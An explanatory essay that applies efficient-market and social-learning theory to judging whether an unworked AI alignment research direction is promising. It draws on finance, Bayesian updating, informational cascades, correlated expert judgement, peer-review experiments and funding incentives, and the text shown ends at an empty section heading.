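# Efficient-market reasoning about unworked alignment research directions

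## What does it mean to treat a research field like a market?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. People who enter the field have to choose a direction, meaning a line of research broad enough to occupy a person or a team for a year or more, such as working out what the parts of a neural network compute or using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems. Many directions have several groups working on them, but some have almost nobody or, so far as anyone knows, nobody. It is hard for a person choosing what to work on to judge these unworked (or empty) directions. Informed people may have looked at such a direction and judged it unpromising, in which case a newcomer will probably waste a year on it. Or the field may have missed it, in which case the first person to work on it could achieve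 more than they would by joining a crowded direction.

Economists have long argued about a similar problem: if a share is cheap, why has nobody bought it already? Efficient-market reasoning treats the behaviour of other capable people as evidence about an opportunity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, applied this reasoning to his own field in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Almost nobody worked on alignment before 2015. Should he have inferred from the absence of academics that there was no productive work to do?

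### The banknote on the pavement

The usual introduction to the subject is a joke about two economists walking down the street. One spots a $20 bill, and the other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up.

A $20 bill lying on a quiet street could easily be real. Yudkowsky once asked twenty youngish people whether they had ever found a $20 bill lying about, and five had. But if a bill has been on the floor of Grand Central Station for several hours, thousands of people who like money have walked past it, so it is probably fake or glued down.

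The formal version is the efficient-market hypothesis. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, competition brings this about because traders buy a share when they have evidence it will be worth more, which pushes the price up until they can no longer profit from that evidence.

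Fama admitted that the definition was too general to test, so he stated it mathematically. If Φ is the information available today and r is the return on a share over the next period, then E(r | Φ) is the return one should expect given that information. In an efficient market, the surprise, r − E(r | Φ), averages zero whatever Φ is, and no trading rule that uses only Φ can beat the normal return on average. Prices can still fluctuate. A share might have a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying the same. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0.

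The strength of the efficiency claim depends on how much information Φ includes. Fama sorted the tests of his day by whether Φ held only past prices, all public announcements, or also what insiders knew. He found no important evidence against efficiency in the first two cases and a little in the third. He called the full hypothesis extreme and said nobody should expect it to be literally true. He also pointed out that disagreement among investors doesn't make a market inefficient unless some of them consistently make better judgments than those reflected in the price.

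Efficiency is therefore always relative to somebody's knowledge. The same share price can be efficient relative to an amateur with a newspaper and inefficient relative to a finance director who has seen next quarter's accounts. Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligent AI estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Its estimate will be off by some amount, but you can't predict the direction, because the AI has already taken into account any reason you can think of for an underestimate. An observer who knows more than the AI might well predict the error. So a claim that alignment is an efficient field has to specify whose knowledge it is efficient relative to.

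Taken literally, the joke also undermines itself, because if everyone assumes somebody else would have picked the bill up and walks on, it stays on the ground. For this reason, the economist John Kay sees a contradiction at the centre of the hypothesis. He cites the investor Warren Buffett's complaint that its adherents saw that the market was frequently efficient and concluded that it always was.

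*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) turned the contradiction into a model. A risky asset pays u = θ + ε. Any trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay can still infer some of θ from the price, which moves when informed traders buy and sell. They can't infer all of it because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. Without this noise, the price would reveal θ completely, and traders would stop paying for information they could get from the price. But then the price would carry no information, and if c is not too high, someone would benefit from paying again, so the market would never reach an equilibrium.

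With noise it does settle, at the point where paying and not paying leave a trader equally well off. Rearranged, the condition that Grossman and Stiglitz derive for a market where some traders pay and others do not is

Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac),

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with the uncertainty of someone who paid for the information. If the product ac is 0.05, the first has about 11% more variance than the second; if it is 0.2, about 49% more. The price stays wrong by just enough to pay the people who correct it, a state that Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Fama (1991), in a sequel to his review, made the strong version of the hypothesis conditional on the costs of information and trading.

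Much the same is true of research. Finding out whether a direction is good takes time, sometimes months, and people won't spend that time if they expect to gain nothing from it. So even a healthy field should have some promising directions that nobody has found, and more of them where checking takes longer.

How efficient share markets are in practice is still in dispute, and Swedroe (2026) describes the latest exchange. Cliff Asness of the investment firm AQR argued in 2024 that prices had become less connected to companies' real performance. In April 2026 a BlackRock team replied with data on more than 3,000 US shares a year from 2004 to 2024, and found that prices still predict a company's cash flow a year ahead. Prices had become better at predicting revenue and worse at predicting profit margins, which fits the kind of data investors can buy. Of the 20 most popular "alternative" data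 products in 2021, such as card transactions and web traffic, 12 clearly tracked revenue and one tracked costs. So even in a market that thousands of professionals search every day, prices reflect some kinds of information better than others, and they do best where somebody sells the data.

### Efficient, exploitable, adequate

The banknote joke combines three ideas that Yudkowsky separates. A market or field is efficient, relative to you, if you cannot predictably improve on its judgements with what you know. An error is exploitable if an individual who sees it can gain by acting on it. A system is adequate if it already takes the important opportunities that require few resources. Claims of adequacy need to state the goal, because a health system might be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 and very bad at something else.

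Errors that nobody can exploit are common. The photo-sharing start-up Color Labs raised $41 million, including $20 million from the prestigious venture capital firm Sequoia. Practically everyone on the forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and the team sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The forum's users made nothing from their correct prediction because nobody can short-sell a start-up (borrow its shares, sell them, and buy them back for less after the price falls). Similarly, optimists in a boom town can bid prices far above what the houses will later fetch, and sceptics can only decline to buy. But any investor can buy a house priced far below its worth, so Yudkowsky expects a frothy housing market to contain plenty of overpriced houses and very few bargains.

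Research directions resemble houses in that nobody can short them, so a crowd can stay on a poor direction for years without anyone profiting from the mistake. But anyone with the skills and a year's salary can take up a good neglected direction, much as an investor can buy an underpriced house. If the parallel holds, overcrowded bad directions should be more common than neglected good ones, and examples of the field pursuing bad directions are weak evidence that it has overlooked a particular good one. The parallel is weakest on funding, because a property investor needs only money, while a researcher usually has to find a funder who also recognizes the opportunity.

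Yudkowsky illustrates inadequacy with his wife's seasonal affective disorder, a winter depression that the standard treatment, half an hour in front of a 10,000-lux lightbox, had not cured. He searched for reports of anyone trying far more light, found none, and strung up about 130 LED bulbs, which seem to have mostly cured her. If the method worked in general, it might help something like 3% of Americans at around $1,000 each, so an adequate medical system would have tested it long ago. Yudkowsky could exploit this gap to help his wife, but he expected neither money nor fame from it, because plenty of capable people already compete for both and few of them get either by inventing unusual lamps.

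One patient without a control is weak evidence about light. The example isn't strong evidence about medicine either, because Yudkowsky checked the literature with little more than web searches and a used $6 book, and he would have bet at roughly even odds that some researcher had already tried the idea. But it does show that adequacy is the property that matters when nobody is working on a direction. The argument "Nobody works on this, so it can't be good" assumes that the field is adequate, meaning that it would have taken up the direction if it were good at reducing the risks from AI. But researchers mostly earn their living by publishing. They may compete so hard for publications that they leave no easy paper unwritten, and still leave important work undone. A newcomer who wants a career would have to win that same competition, while one who only wants the work done needs enough money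 to live on while doing it.

### Charity and the three-year rule

Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to philanthropy in 2013, in GiveWell's *Broad market efficiency*. GiveWell, which he co-founded, looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. Karnofsky supposed that people are rewarded for doing good, if only with recognition or pride, so the easiest opportunities should get funded without GiveWell's help. He had at first expected this market to work very badly, because donors seemed to chase good stories, but experience raised his estimate of its efficiency "substantially (though not overwhelmingly)".

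Several surprises led to the change. GiveWell had thought meta-research, the study of how to improve research itself, was promising and ignored, then found that several major funders were interested in it. Tens of millions of dollars were going into detecting asteroids, a cause that had sounded far-fetched enough to be neglected. US government spending on biodefence had risen from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget, according to the Sloan Foundation, which had funded work in that area. Karnofsky concluded that it was nearly impossible to find a promising area that everyone ignored, though many might be short of money. A dry or weird cause was not necessarily neglected, so one had to find out who was working on it.

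He treated efficiency as a matter of degree, and the degree affects how a donor should search. In a very inefficient market, the donor can hold out for a project that is good in every respect, but in a very efficient one, their best chance is to use what they happen to know from personal experience.

The finding applies only partly to research directions. GiveWell looked at causes the size of asteroid defence, each of which contains many year-long projects, so every cause can have funders while most of the projects have nobody working on them. Brian Tomasik, a writer on ethics, commented on the post that it is unsurprising for an area to have some people in it, and that this doesn't mean they have studied it enough.

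The *Efficient Market Hypothesis* page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, lists posts that try to apply the idea to vaccination, charity and academia. The most practical for a working researcher is "The Efficient Market Hypothesis in Research" (July 2021), by a language-technology researcher who writes as libai. In this version, the banknote is an open problem that existing tools could solve, and it is gone once a researcher publishes a solution. The release of the language model BERT in 2018 made many such problems solvable at once. By the middle of 2019, libai writes, researchers had finished all the straightforward applications.

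libai draws a rule of thumb from this. If an idea is fairly obvious and the tools for it have existed for about three years or more, someone has probably done it already or it is no good. An idea has better prospects if the tools are a few months old, if it needs data that others lack, or if it depends on a rare combination of insights. The rule applies more strongly to outsiders than to specialists, who do notice gaps in areas only a handful of people understand.

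The three-year rule has striking exceptions. Physicists invented Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of computing probabilities by random sampling, in the early 1950s. Statisticians could have applied it to Bayesian problems immediately, but they only began to do so around 1990. Robert Gallager published his low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, in 1963. In 1996 David MacKay and Radford Neal showed that a slight variation on them came very close to the theoretical limit on performance, which textbooks had for years described as unlikely ever to be approached in practice. Anyone who applied the three-year rule in 1970 would have dismissed both ideas. In response to these cases, libai agreed that the rule holds better for incremental research than for groundbreaking ideas. Two famous cases don't show how often such delays happen, but they suggest that the rule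 is safer for a paper-sized idea than for a direction that would take years to prove itself.

All of these extensions lack a price, which is what made Fama's definition precise. A share price combines thousands of private judgements into one public number, and an investor who disagrees with it can trade against it and move it. Charity has no such price, and Tomasik thought efficiency inherently less plausible there because donors share no common unit of good. Research has no price either. An observer can only count the people working on a direction, and perhaps the grants, and read their publications. When a share trades at $3, somebody has backed that valuation with money, whereas a count of zero researchers could mean that thirty people considered the direction and dropped it or that nobody has ever thought of it.

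## How much does the absence of researchers tell us?

The answer depends mostly on how many informed people have considered the direction and how likely each was to pursue it if it was good. We can use these quantities in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to estimate how much the absence of researchers should lower our confidence in the direction.

### The calculation

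Let n be the number of informed people who have seriously considered a direction. Each of them takes it up with probability g if it is good and with probability b if it is bad, where "good" means good at some stated goal, such as reducing the risks from AI. A person leaves a good direction alone with probability 1 − g. If everyone decides independently, all n people leave a good direction alone with probability (1 − g)^n, and a bad one with probability (1 − b)^n. The likelihood ratio is how probable it is that a direction is empty if it is good, divided by how probable that is if it is bad:

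likelihood ratio = ((1 − g) / (1 − b))^n

To update on finding the direction empty, multiply the odds that it is good by this ratio.

Suppose a direction looks 10% likely to be good, or odds of 1 to 9, before you find out whether anyone works on it. Suppose also that an informed person who considers it has a 20% chance of working on it if it is good and a 2% chance if it is bad. The 20% is low because most informed people have other work and can't drop it for every promising idea. If 20 people have considered the direction, the chance that none of them works on it is 1.2% if it is good (0.8^20) and 67% if it is bad (0.98^20). The ratio is about 0.017, so learning that nobody works on it lowers the odds to roughly 1 to 520, or about a 0.2% chance that the direction is good.

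If only two people have considered it, the ratio is 0.64/0.96 = 0.67, and the chance falls only to about 7%. If nobody has, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. Each refusal lowers the odds by only 18%, so the absence of researchers is strong evidence only when many people have turned the direction down.

The value of g matters as much as n does. If good work on a direction is hard to publish, or funders won't pay for it, few people will take it up however promising they think it is. The table shows the chance that the direction is good when g is 0.2 and 0.05, with everything else unchanged.

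| People who considered it (n) | Chance it is good, g = 0.2 | Chance it is good, g = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 5.6% |

If g falls to 0.02, the same as b, people are no more likely to take up a good direction than a bad one, and no number of refusals is evidence about whether a direction is good. In a field where weak directions yield quick papers and good ones take years to show a result, g could even fall below b. With g at 0.01, 20 refusals would slightly raise the chance that the direction is good, to 12%. So assuming that a field is adequate means assuming, among other things, that g is well above b.

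### How a direction comes to be empty

What an absence of researchers implies about a direction's merit depends on why they are absent. If nobody has thought of the direction, their absence is no evidence either way. That is a strong assumption, because an idea that occurs to one person has often occurred to others.

If people thought of the direction and rejected it, the calculation applies as it stands. But researchers can work on only one or two things at a time, so they may have rejected it just because they preferred another. If a direction is everyone's second choice, no one will be working on it, just as if everyone thought it was hopeless.

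Sometimes people want to work on a direction but can't get paid for it, or expect the work to ruin their chances of a job. Their absence is no evidence against the direction, though a funder's decision may be. A funder counts toward n if they read a proposal closely and declined it on its merits, but not if they ran out of money or never support that kind of work.

Other directions were impossible until recently because they needed a model, a dataset or a mathematical tool that didn't exist. Nobody applied BERT before its release, for example, but that was no reason to avoid applying it afterward. For these directions, n should include only the people who have considered the direction since it became possible.

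The worst case for a newcomer is a direction that somebody tried for six months and dropped without publishing anything, since the newcomer may never hear of the attempt. This is a version of the file-drawer problem, the tendency of researchers to leave inconclusive results unpublished. A real attempt is better evidence than a brief look. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-month attempt would come to nothing 40% of the time on a good direction and 95% of the time on a bad one. The ratio is 0.42, so one unpublished failure is about as strong evidence as four refusals from people who only thought about the direction. On its own, it would lower the chance that the direction in the example is good from 10% to about 4.5%.

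### Guessing how many people looked

Usually n is unknown. Suppose you think it equally likely that 20 people have considered an empty direction and that nobody has. The chance that the direction is good is then about 6%, not the 1.4% that the table gives for the average, n = 10. Twenty informed people would rarely all pass over a good direction, so almost all of that 6% comes from the possibility that nobody looked.

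Herrera and Hörner modeled this problem formally in *Biased Social Learning* (2012). In the model, people come across an investment opportunity at random times. Each person has some private evidence about whether it is good and can see who invested earlier, but not who declined or who had the chance to invest. Herrera and Hörner ask how many scientists have dropped a new idea because they reasonably believed someone had probably thought of it already.

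In a simplified version of their model that includes time, an average of λ people a year consider a direction, and g and b stay fixed. The likelihood ratio after t years in which nobody takes it up is then e^(−λt(g − b)). With two people a year and the numbers used above, the chance that the direction is good falls from 10% to about 7% after one year, 4% after three years and 0.3% after ten. libai's three-year rule for research ideas follows the same logic, and under this formula the right number of years depends on how many people consider the direction.

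In the full model, g and b change over time. The longer nobody invests, the more each newcomer suspects that others have declined, and the stronger the private evidence they want before investing. People then decline more often whether or not the opportunity is good, so each further year without investment is weaker evidence than the last. If there is a limit to how strong anyone's private evidence can be, a good opportunity may never receive investment. In one of Herrera and Hörner's examples, the opportunity starts at even odds of being good and costs half of what it would return if good. If private evidence can multiply the odds by at most about 2.7, their formula gives a 14% chance that nobody ever invests in a good opportunity. With no limit on the strength of private evidence, the chance is zero, because someone eventually arrives with strong enough evidence to invest anyway.

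In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested how people react when they see that nobody has invested. Their 195 participants were mostly students at University College London. Each participant had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and knew how many earlier participants had invested, but not how many had declined or their own place in the queue.

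According to the theory for this set-up, seeing no investors should count for no more than one unfavourable signal, however large the group. In a large group a good project would soon attract somebody, so a person who sees no investors is probably near the front of the queue. In the worked example, the same reasoning keeps the likelihood ratio at or above b/g, or 0.1, which leaves the chance at about 1% instead of 0.2%. The limit applies only to someone with no idea whether they are early or late, and most researchers at least know how old their tools are.

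A participant with a favourable signal and no visible investors should therefore always have invested. Participants in this position invested 71% of the time in groups of three, but only 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of 19. Cavatorta and colleagues conclude that people treat an absence of investors as worse news than it is. The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest, because in the larger groups the odds in favour of investing were barely better than even (1.03 to 1 in groups of ten), so participants lost almost nothing by staying out.

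### Why twenty opinions may be worth two

The calculation also assumed that all 20 people decided independently. If they watched one another, many may have refused because others did. An informational cascade begins when people can infer so much from earlier choices that it makes sense to ignore their own evidence.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a sequence of choices that applies just as well to researchers. Say a direction is equally likely to be good or bad, and each person's private impression of it is right 70% of the time. Ada's impression is unfavourable, so she declines. Ben knows she declined. If his impression is also unfavourable, he declines too. If it is favourable, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he declines. Cleo's impression is favourable,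 but she can infer that Ada's was unfavourable and that Ben's probably was too, so she puts the chance that the direction is good at 43% and declines.

Cleo would have declined whatever her impression was, so nobody can learn anything from her choice. The next person is in the same position and also declines, as does everyone afterwards. An onlooker should therefore put the chance that the direction is good at about 25%, whether two people have declined or 200.

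With impressions of this quality, the model gives a 25% chance that everybody ends up rejecting a good direction. If 21 people instead voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong less than 3% of the time.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, reached the same idea independently and gave a more extreme example. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, and the prior odds favour restaurant A by 51 to 49. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that B is better, but the one person with a tip for A chooses first. The second person's tip cancels out that choice, so they rely on the prior odds and go to A. Everyone else follows, although the hundred tips together make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee suggests that the same influence affects academics when they choose a "hot" topic.

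Cascades may also occur outside models. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. But most laboratory studies have found that people trust their own signals more than they should according to the theory, which would make cascades rarer. Researchers also explain their choices to one another, whereas people in the models see only what others chose. The models fit best when researchers hear only that a respected group considered an idea and decided not to pursue it.

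A cascade breaks easily because it rests on so little evidence. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, one public result is enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again, even if that result is slightly less informative than a single person's impression. The researchers offer Iowa's farmers as a possible example. The farmers interviewed had waited nine years on average between hearing of hybrid corn and planting it, and then nearly all of them adopted it, probably because better information had arrived. If a cascade of refusals has emptied a research direction, a small published experiment could reopen it.

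People who never see one another's decisions can still make the same mistakes if they had the same teachers and read the same papers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this costs. Let ρ be the correlation between two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Then J experts are worth

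J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of independent judgements. At a correlation of 0.47, 20 experts are worth two. Adding more barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.1.

Correlations that high are common. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe 13 staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of how many pages the magazine would sell had an average correlation of 0.60. Broomell and Budescu also cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 or more among economic modellers. But correlations between forecasts can overstate the problem, because the formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

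Errors are easier to measure on questions with known answers, and recent studies have measured them in AI models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

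Other panels give similar results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Language models answering short questions are only roughly comparable to researchers judging year-long projects, but these panels show that judges from different makers can share many errors, and the same may be true of researchers from different laboratories. A newcomer who asks nine chatbots whether a direction is promising may also be getting only about two independent opinions.

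If the 20 people in the worked example are worth only two independent opinions, the chance that the direction is good is about 7%, compared with 0.2% if all 20 are independent. This is only a rough correction, because Clemen and Winkler's formula applies to numerical estimates and the example involves yes-or-no decisions. The effective number of opinions also doesn't measure how good the judgements are. If all 20 people rejected a direction because of the same valid proof that it can't work, they count as one opinion, but that opinion is enough to rule the direction out.

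### Finding out who looked

A newcomer can often replace guesses about n with evidence. The best kind is a written rejection, such as a forum post in which a team explains why it stopped, a paper that gives reasons for not using the approach, or a funder's published reasons for declining a proposal. An abandoned code repository or an old workshop abstract with no follow-up suggests somebody tried.

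The other method is to ask people. A researcher who has seriously considered a direction can usually state their objection to it and say what would change their mind. One who says only that it doesn't sound promising has probably only heard of it, or is repeating someone else's view, and shouldn't count towards n.

Establishing that nobody has looked at a direction takes more conversations than one might expect. In a field of 200 people where 20 have considered the direction, there is about a one in three chance that ten people picked at random will include none of them. If you ask 30 people, the chance falls to about 3%. Asking the people most likely to have had the idea is quicker than picking at random, and they are also the most likely to know of a failed attempt that nobody wrote up.

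The answers also help estimate the effective number. Five people who give the same objection and trace it to the same talk count as one judgement. The count is closer to five if they come from different backgrounds and raise different objections.

We also learn more from researchers' reasons for turning down a direction than from the number who turned it down. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues compares groups whose members see only one another's choices with groups whose members also see the private evidence behind them. Groups that can see the evidence keep accumulating it and eventually settle on the right choice. A newcomer can also check a stated objection. If a researcher says that the direction failed in 2022 because the models of the time couldn't follow the instructions, the newcomer can run the same test on a current model, perhaps in an afternoon.

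## What makes a field pick up good ideas, and do research fields qualify?

A lack of work on a direction is a warning sign only if informed people are more likely to take up good directions than bad ones. In the market for a large company's shares, five conditions produce a similar tendency. Many informed people watch the price, they earn more when they are right, and they soon find out whether they were. Someone who sees an error can usually raise the money to act on it, and can profit whether the price is too high or too low. Research meets some of these conditions, and the number varies with the kind of work.

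### How research compares with a share market

A large field has thousands of capable people, but few of them can judge any particular direction. This matters less in a market, because a few well-informed traders with enough money can move a price by themselves. In research, one person can start work on a direction nobody is working on but can't make colleagues adopt the results. Getting a field to drop a bad theory is harder still. If the flaw is statistical and most people in the field know little statistics, the few who see the flaw will sound like any other critics, and the theory will probably survive until an experiment contradicts it.

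Researchers are also rewarded less directly than traders. A trader who buys a share at $10 and sells it at $15 keeps the $5, whatever anyone thinks of the reasoning. Researchers depend on the opinions of reviewers, hiring committees and funders, who must judge most work years before anyone knows where it will lead.

People find out whether their ideas were right much sooner in some kinds of work than in others. A trader who bets on next quarter's sales has an answer in three months, and a researcher who tests a new training method on a standard benchmark may have one in three days. But someone who develops a theory of how future AI systems will behave may wait ten years, and even then people may disagree about whether the theory was right.

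Research fields do worst at rewarding bets against bad ideas. Nobody can short a research direction, and a paper that reports only that an approach failed is hard to publish and does little for a career. Researchers who discover that a popular direction is hopeless mostly just leave it.

### Two committees, one pile of papers

Conference reviewing offers a rare chance to measure how reliably a field rewards work. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, which received 1,678 submissions. They picked 170 at random, split the reviewers into two committees, and had both judge those papers independently.

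For the 166 papers that completed the process, the results were:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 39%. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 51% chance of acceptance by the other, compared with 18% for a paper that one committee rejected. So the verdicts were informative, but about half the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had used the other committee.

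In 2021 Alina Beygelzimer and her fellow programme chairs repeated the experiment with 10% of a much larger pool of submissions. Their committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half the accepted papers would again have changed in a second run.

Lawrence also fitted a statistical model to the 2014 review scores. About 46% of the variation came from differences between papers that reviewers agreed on, 9% came from some reviewers being harsher than others, and the rest was individual opinion. When Cortes and Lawrence followed up the papers years later, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they found that review scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. However, accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes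 any correlation among them harder to detect.

Random errors of this kind don't count against any particular direction, but they favour short projects. Suppose every competent paper has a 50% chance of acceptance. A researcher who submits four small papers in two years has only a 6% chance of having none accepted, while one who spends the same two years on a single ambitious paper has a 50% chance. The second researcher can resubmit, and three attempts bring the chance of success to 88%, but each attempt takes months that a student near the end of their funding may not have.

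The experiments also can't detect a mistake the whole field makes. Both committees came from the same community, so if everyone in it undervalued a certain kind of work, both would have rejected it, and their agreement would have looked like reliable reviewing.

### Being right and losing your funding

Efficient-market theory relies on arbitrageurs to correct prices by buying an asset where it is too cheap and selling its equivalent where it is too expensive. In textbooks, this arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that in practice, a small number of specialists do most of it with other people's money. Their clients don't understand the trades well enough to assess them, so they judge the specialists by recent returns.

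For example, suppose an asset is certain to be worth 1.00 in the end, but only the specialists know this. Without them, pessimistic sellers would push its price down to 0.70. The specialists spend all 0.20 of their clients' money on the asset, which raises the price to 0.90. If the pessimists then become gloomier and the price falls to about 0.76, the specialists have lost 15% of their clients' money on paper.

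The clients see only the loss, and some of them withdraw. In the example, every 1% lost shrinks the fund by 1.2%, so the specialists now have 0.164 to invest and must sell about 4% of their holding. They sell even though they know that anyone who buys at 0.76 will eventually make 31%, compared with 11% at the earlier price.

The clients in the model are acting reasonably when they move their money to someone with better results, because they can't tell whether a specialist lost money through bad luck or lack of skill. Shleifer and Vishny think something like this happened to American bank shares in 1990 and 1991. Many investors who specialised in cheap shares bought bank shares as prices fell, lost most of the money they managed as prices kept falling, and had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of the funds had not lasted long enough to benefit.

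A researcher with a good but slow direction is in much the same position. Suppose a funder thinks the direction has a 50% chance of being good, and that a good direction has a 30% chance of producing a clear result within two years, while a bad one has a 5% chance. After two years without a result, the chance that the direction is good falls only to 42%. But if the funder has one grant to give and thinks another applicant's untried direction has a 50% chance of being good, the other applicant gets the whole grant, so a small and reasonable loss of confidence is enough to end the first researcher's work.

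A research funder may have more reason to withdraw than the clients in the model do, because the model's asset always reaches its true value, while a research direction may be bad.

Shleifer and Vishny also note that the problem is smaller when funds don't let clients withdraw for one to three years, when investors use their own money, and when a manager has a long record, since such a manager loses fewer clients after a bad year than a new one does. A permanent academic post, a five-year fellowship or a good reputation protects a researcher in the same ways, so we should expect secure and well-known researchers to start more of the slow directions. When only students and people on one-year contracts have considered a direction, their refusals are weaker evidence against it.

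The same argument implies, by analogy, that good research directions should stay open longest where success takes years to recognise. Professional arbitrage concentrates on bonds and currencies, where specialists can calculate what something is worth and collect their profit quickly, and is scarcer in shares. Shares that look cheap relative to a company's assets have historically had only about a 60% chance of beating the main US index over one year, but a much better chance over five. A manager whose clients review results every year may avoid such a bet even while believing in it.

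### Why nobody fixes it

Funders could in principle be more patient, and journals could publish more failures. In his account of inadequacy, Yudkowsky tries to explain why such changes often don't happen. He names three causes: the people who decide don't bear the consequences, the people who know something can't get others to believe it, or everyone is in an arrangement that no one can leave on their own.

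His main example is intravenous feeding for babies who can't digest food. For decades American hospitals used soybean oil as the source of fat, and many of the babies developed liver damage. In one study of babies who already had such damage, 18 of the 49 on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with four of the 42 on fish oil. A study that small could be misleading, so somebody should have run a bigger one quickly. But scientists give most of the credit to whoever discovers an effect, and prestigious journals seldom publish a study that only confirms it. Running the bigger study would have taken a great deal of work, mostly for the benefit of other people's patients. The US regulator did not approve the fish-oil product until 2018.

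Yudkowsky compares the problem of being believed with the used-car market. If a sound car is worth $10,000 but buyers can't tell it from a bad one, they may offer only $8,000. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, so the cars left on the market are worse on average and buyers offer even less. Funders face a similar problem with research proposals, because every applicant says their work is important. A researcher who knows a direction is good, perhaps from years of unpublished experiments, has to use the same words as one who is mistaken. Funders who have been talked into bad projects by clever people learn to discount clever arguments, including correct ones.

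Scientific publishing is his example of an arrangement that no one can abandon on their own. Researchers send their best work to prestigious journals because universities hire people who publish there, and universities look at those journals because the best work appears in them. A department that ignored journal prestige would risk hiring weaker candidates, and a young researcher who ignored it would risk not being hired. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. A few editorial boards have escaped by resigning together and founding a new journal, but most fields rarely manage that much coordination.

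The same thing can happen to a research direction. A supervisor may think a direction is excellent and still steer a student away from it, because hiring committees won't value the work. The committees may privately like it too, but expect grant reviewers to dislike it. Everyone then correctly predicts how the others will act, and nobody works on the direction even though none of them thinks it is bad.

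The number of simultaneous obstacles also matters. Yudkowsky imagines a field in which researchers want citations and funders want to save lives. A project that would save many lives but earn few citations stays undone only until one researcher is willing to give up the citations, because a funder will then pay for it. If the funders want prestige instead, that researcher can't get a grant, and a single funder who wants to save lives can't find anyone qualified to do the work. So someone who spots a neglected direction should check whether one or two obstacles keep people away. Alignment has some funders who care directly about reducing risk, which removes one of the usual obstacles, at least for directions that those funders understand.

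This scheme explains failures better than it predicts them. Yudkowsky admits that he sorted the causes somewhat arbitrarily, and he counts ordinary human bias as a case of information that people can't pass on. The categories are so loose that one can find a cause for almost any neglected direction, including those not worth pursuing. Using the scheme as evidence requires showing that the cause applies in the particular case, for instance by finding people who wanted to do the work and couldn't get paid for it.

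Genetics offers some more systematic evidence. In *Large-Scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach, Morimoto and colleagues asked why biologists study some human genes heavily and others hardly at all. They found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, together with what was known about related genes in laboratory animals, predicted fairly well how many papers a gene would attract. The same information predicted when the first paper on a gene appeared and how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on it.

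Many of those properties had made certain genes easier to study with the tools of earlier decades. Biologists had good reason to begin with those genes, but they kept favoring them after the tools improved. Stoeger and colleagues also found that young scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to later run their own laboratories. Those scientists may have differed from their peers in other ways, so their choice of gene may not have caused the whole gap. But a doctoral student who knew the figure would have had a strong reason to choose a well-known gene, however important an obscure one might be. The lack of research on an obscure gene therefore reflects old equipment and job prospects more than the gene's role in disease.

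### Methods that waited for decades

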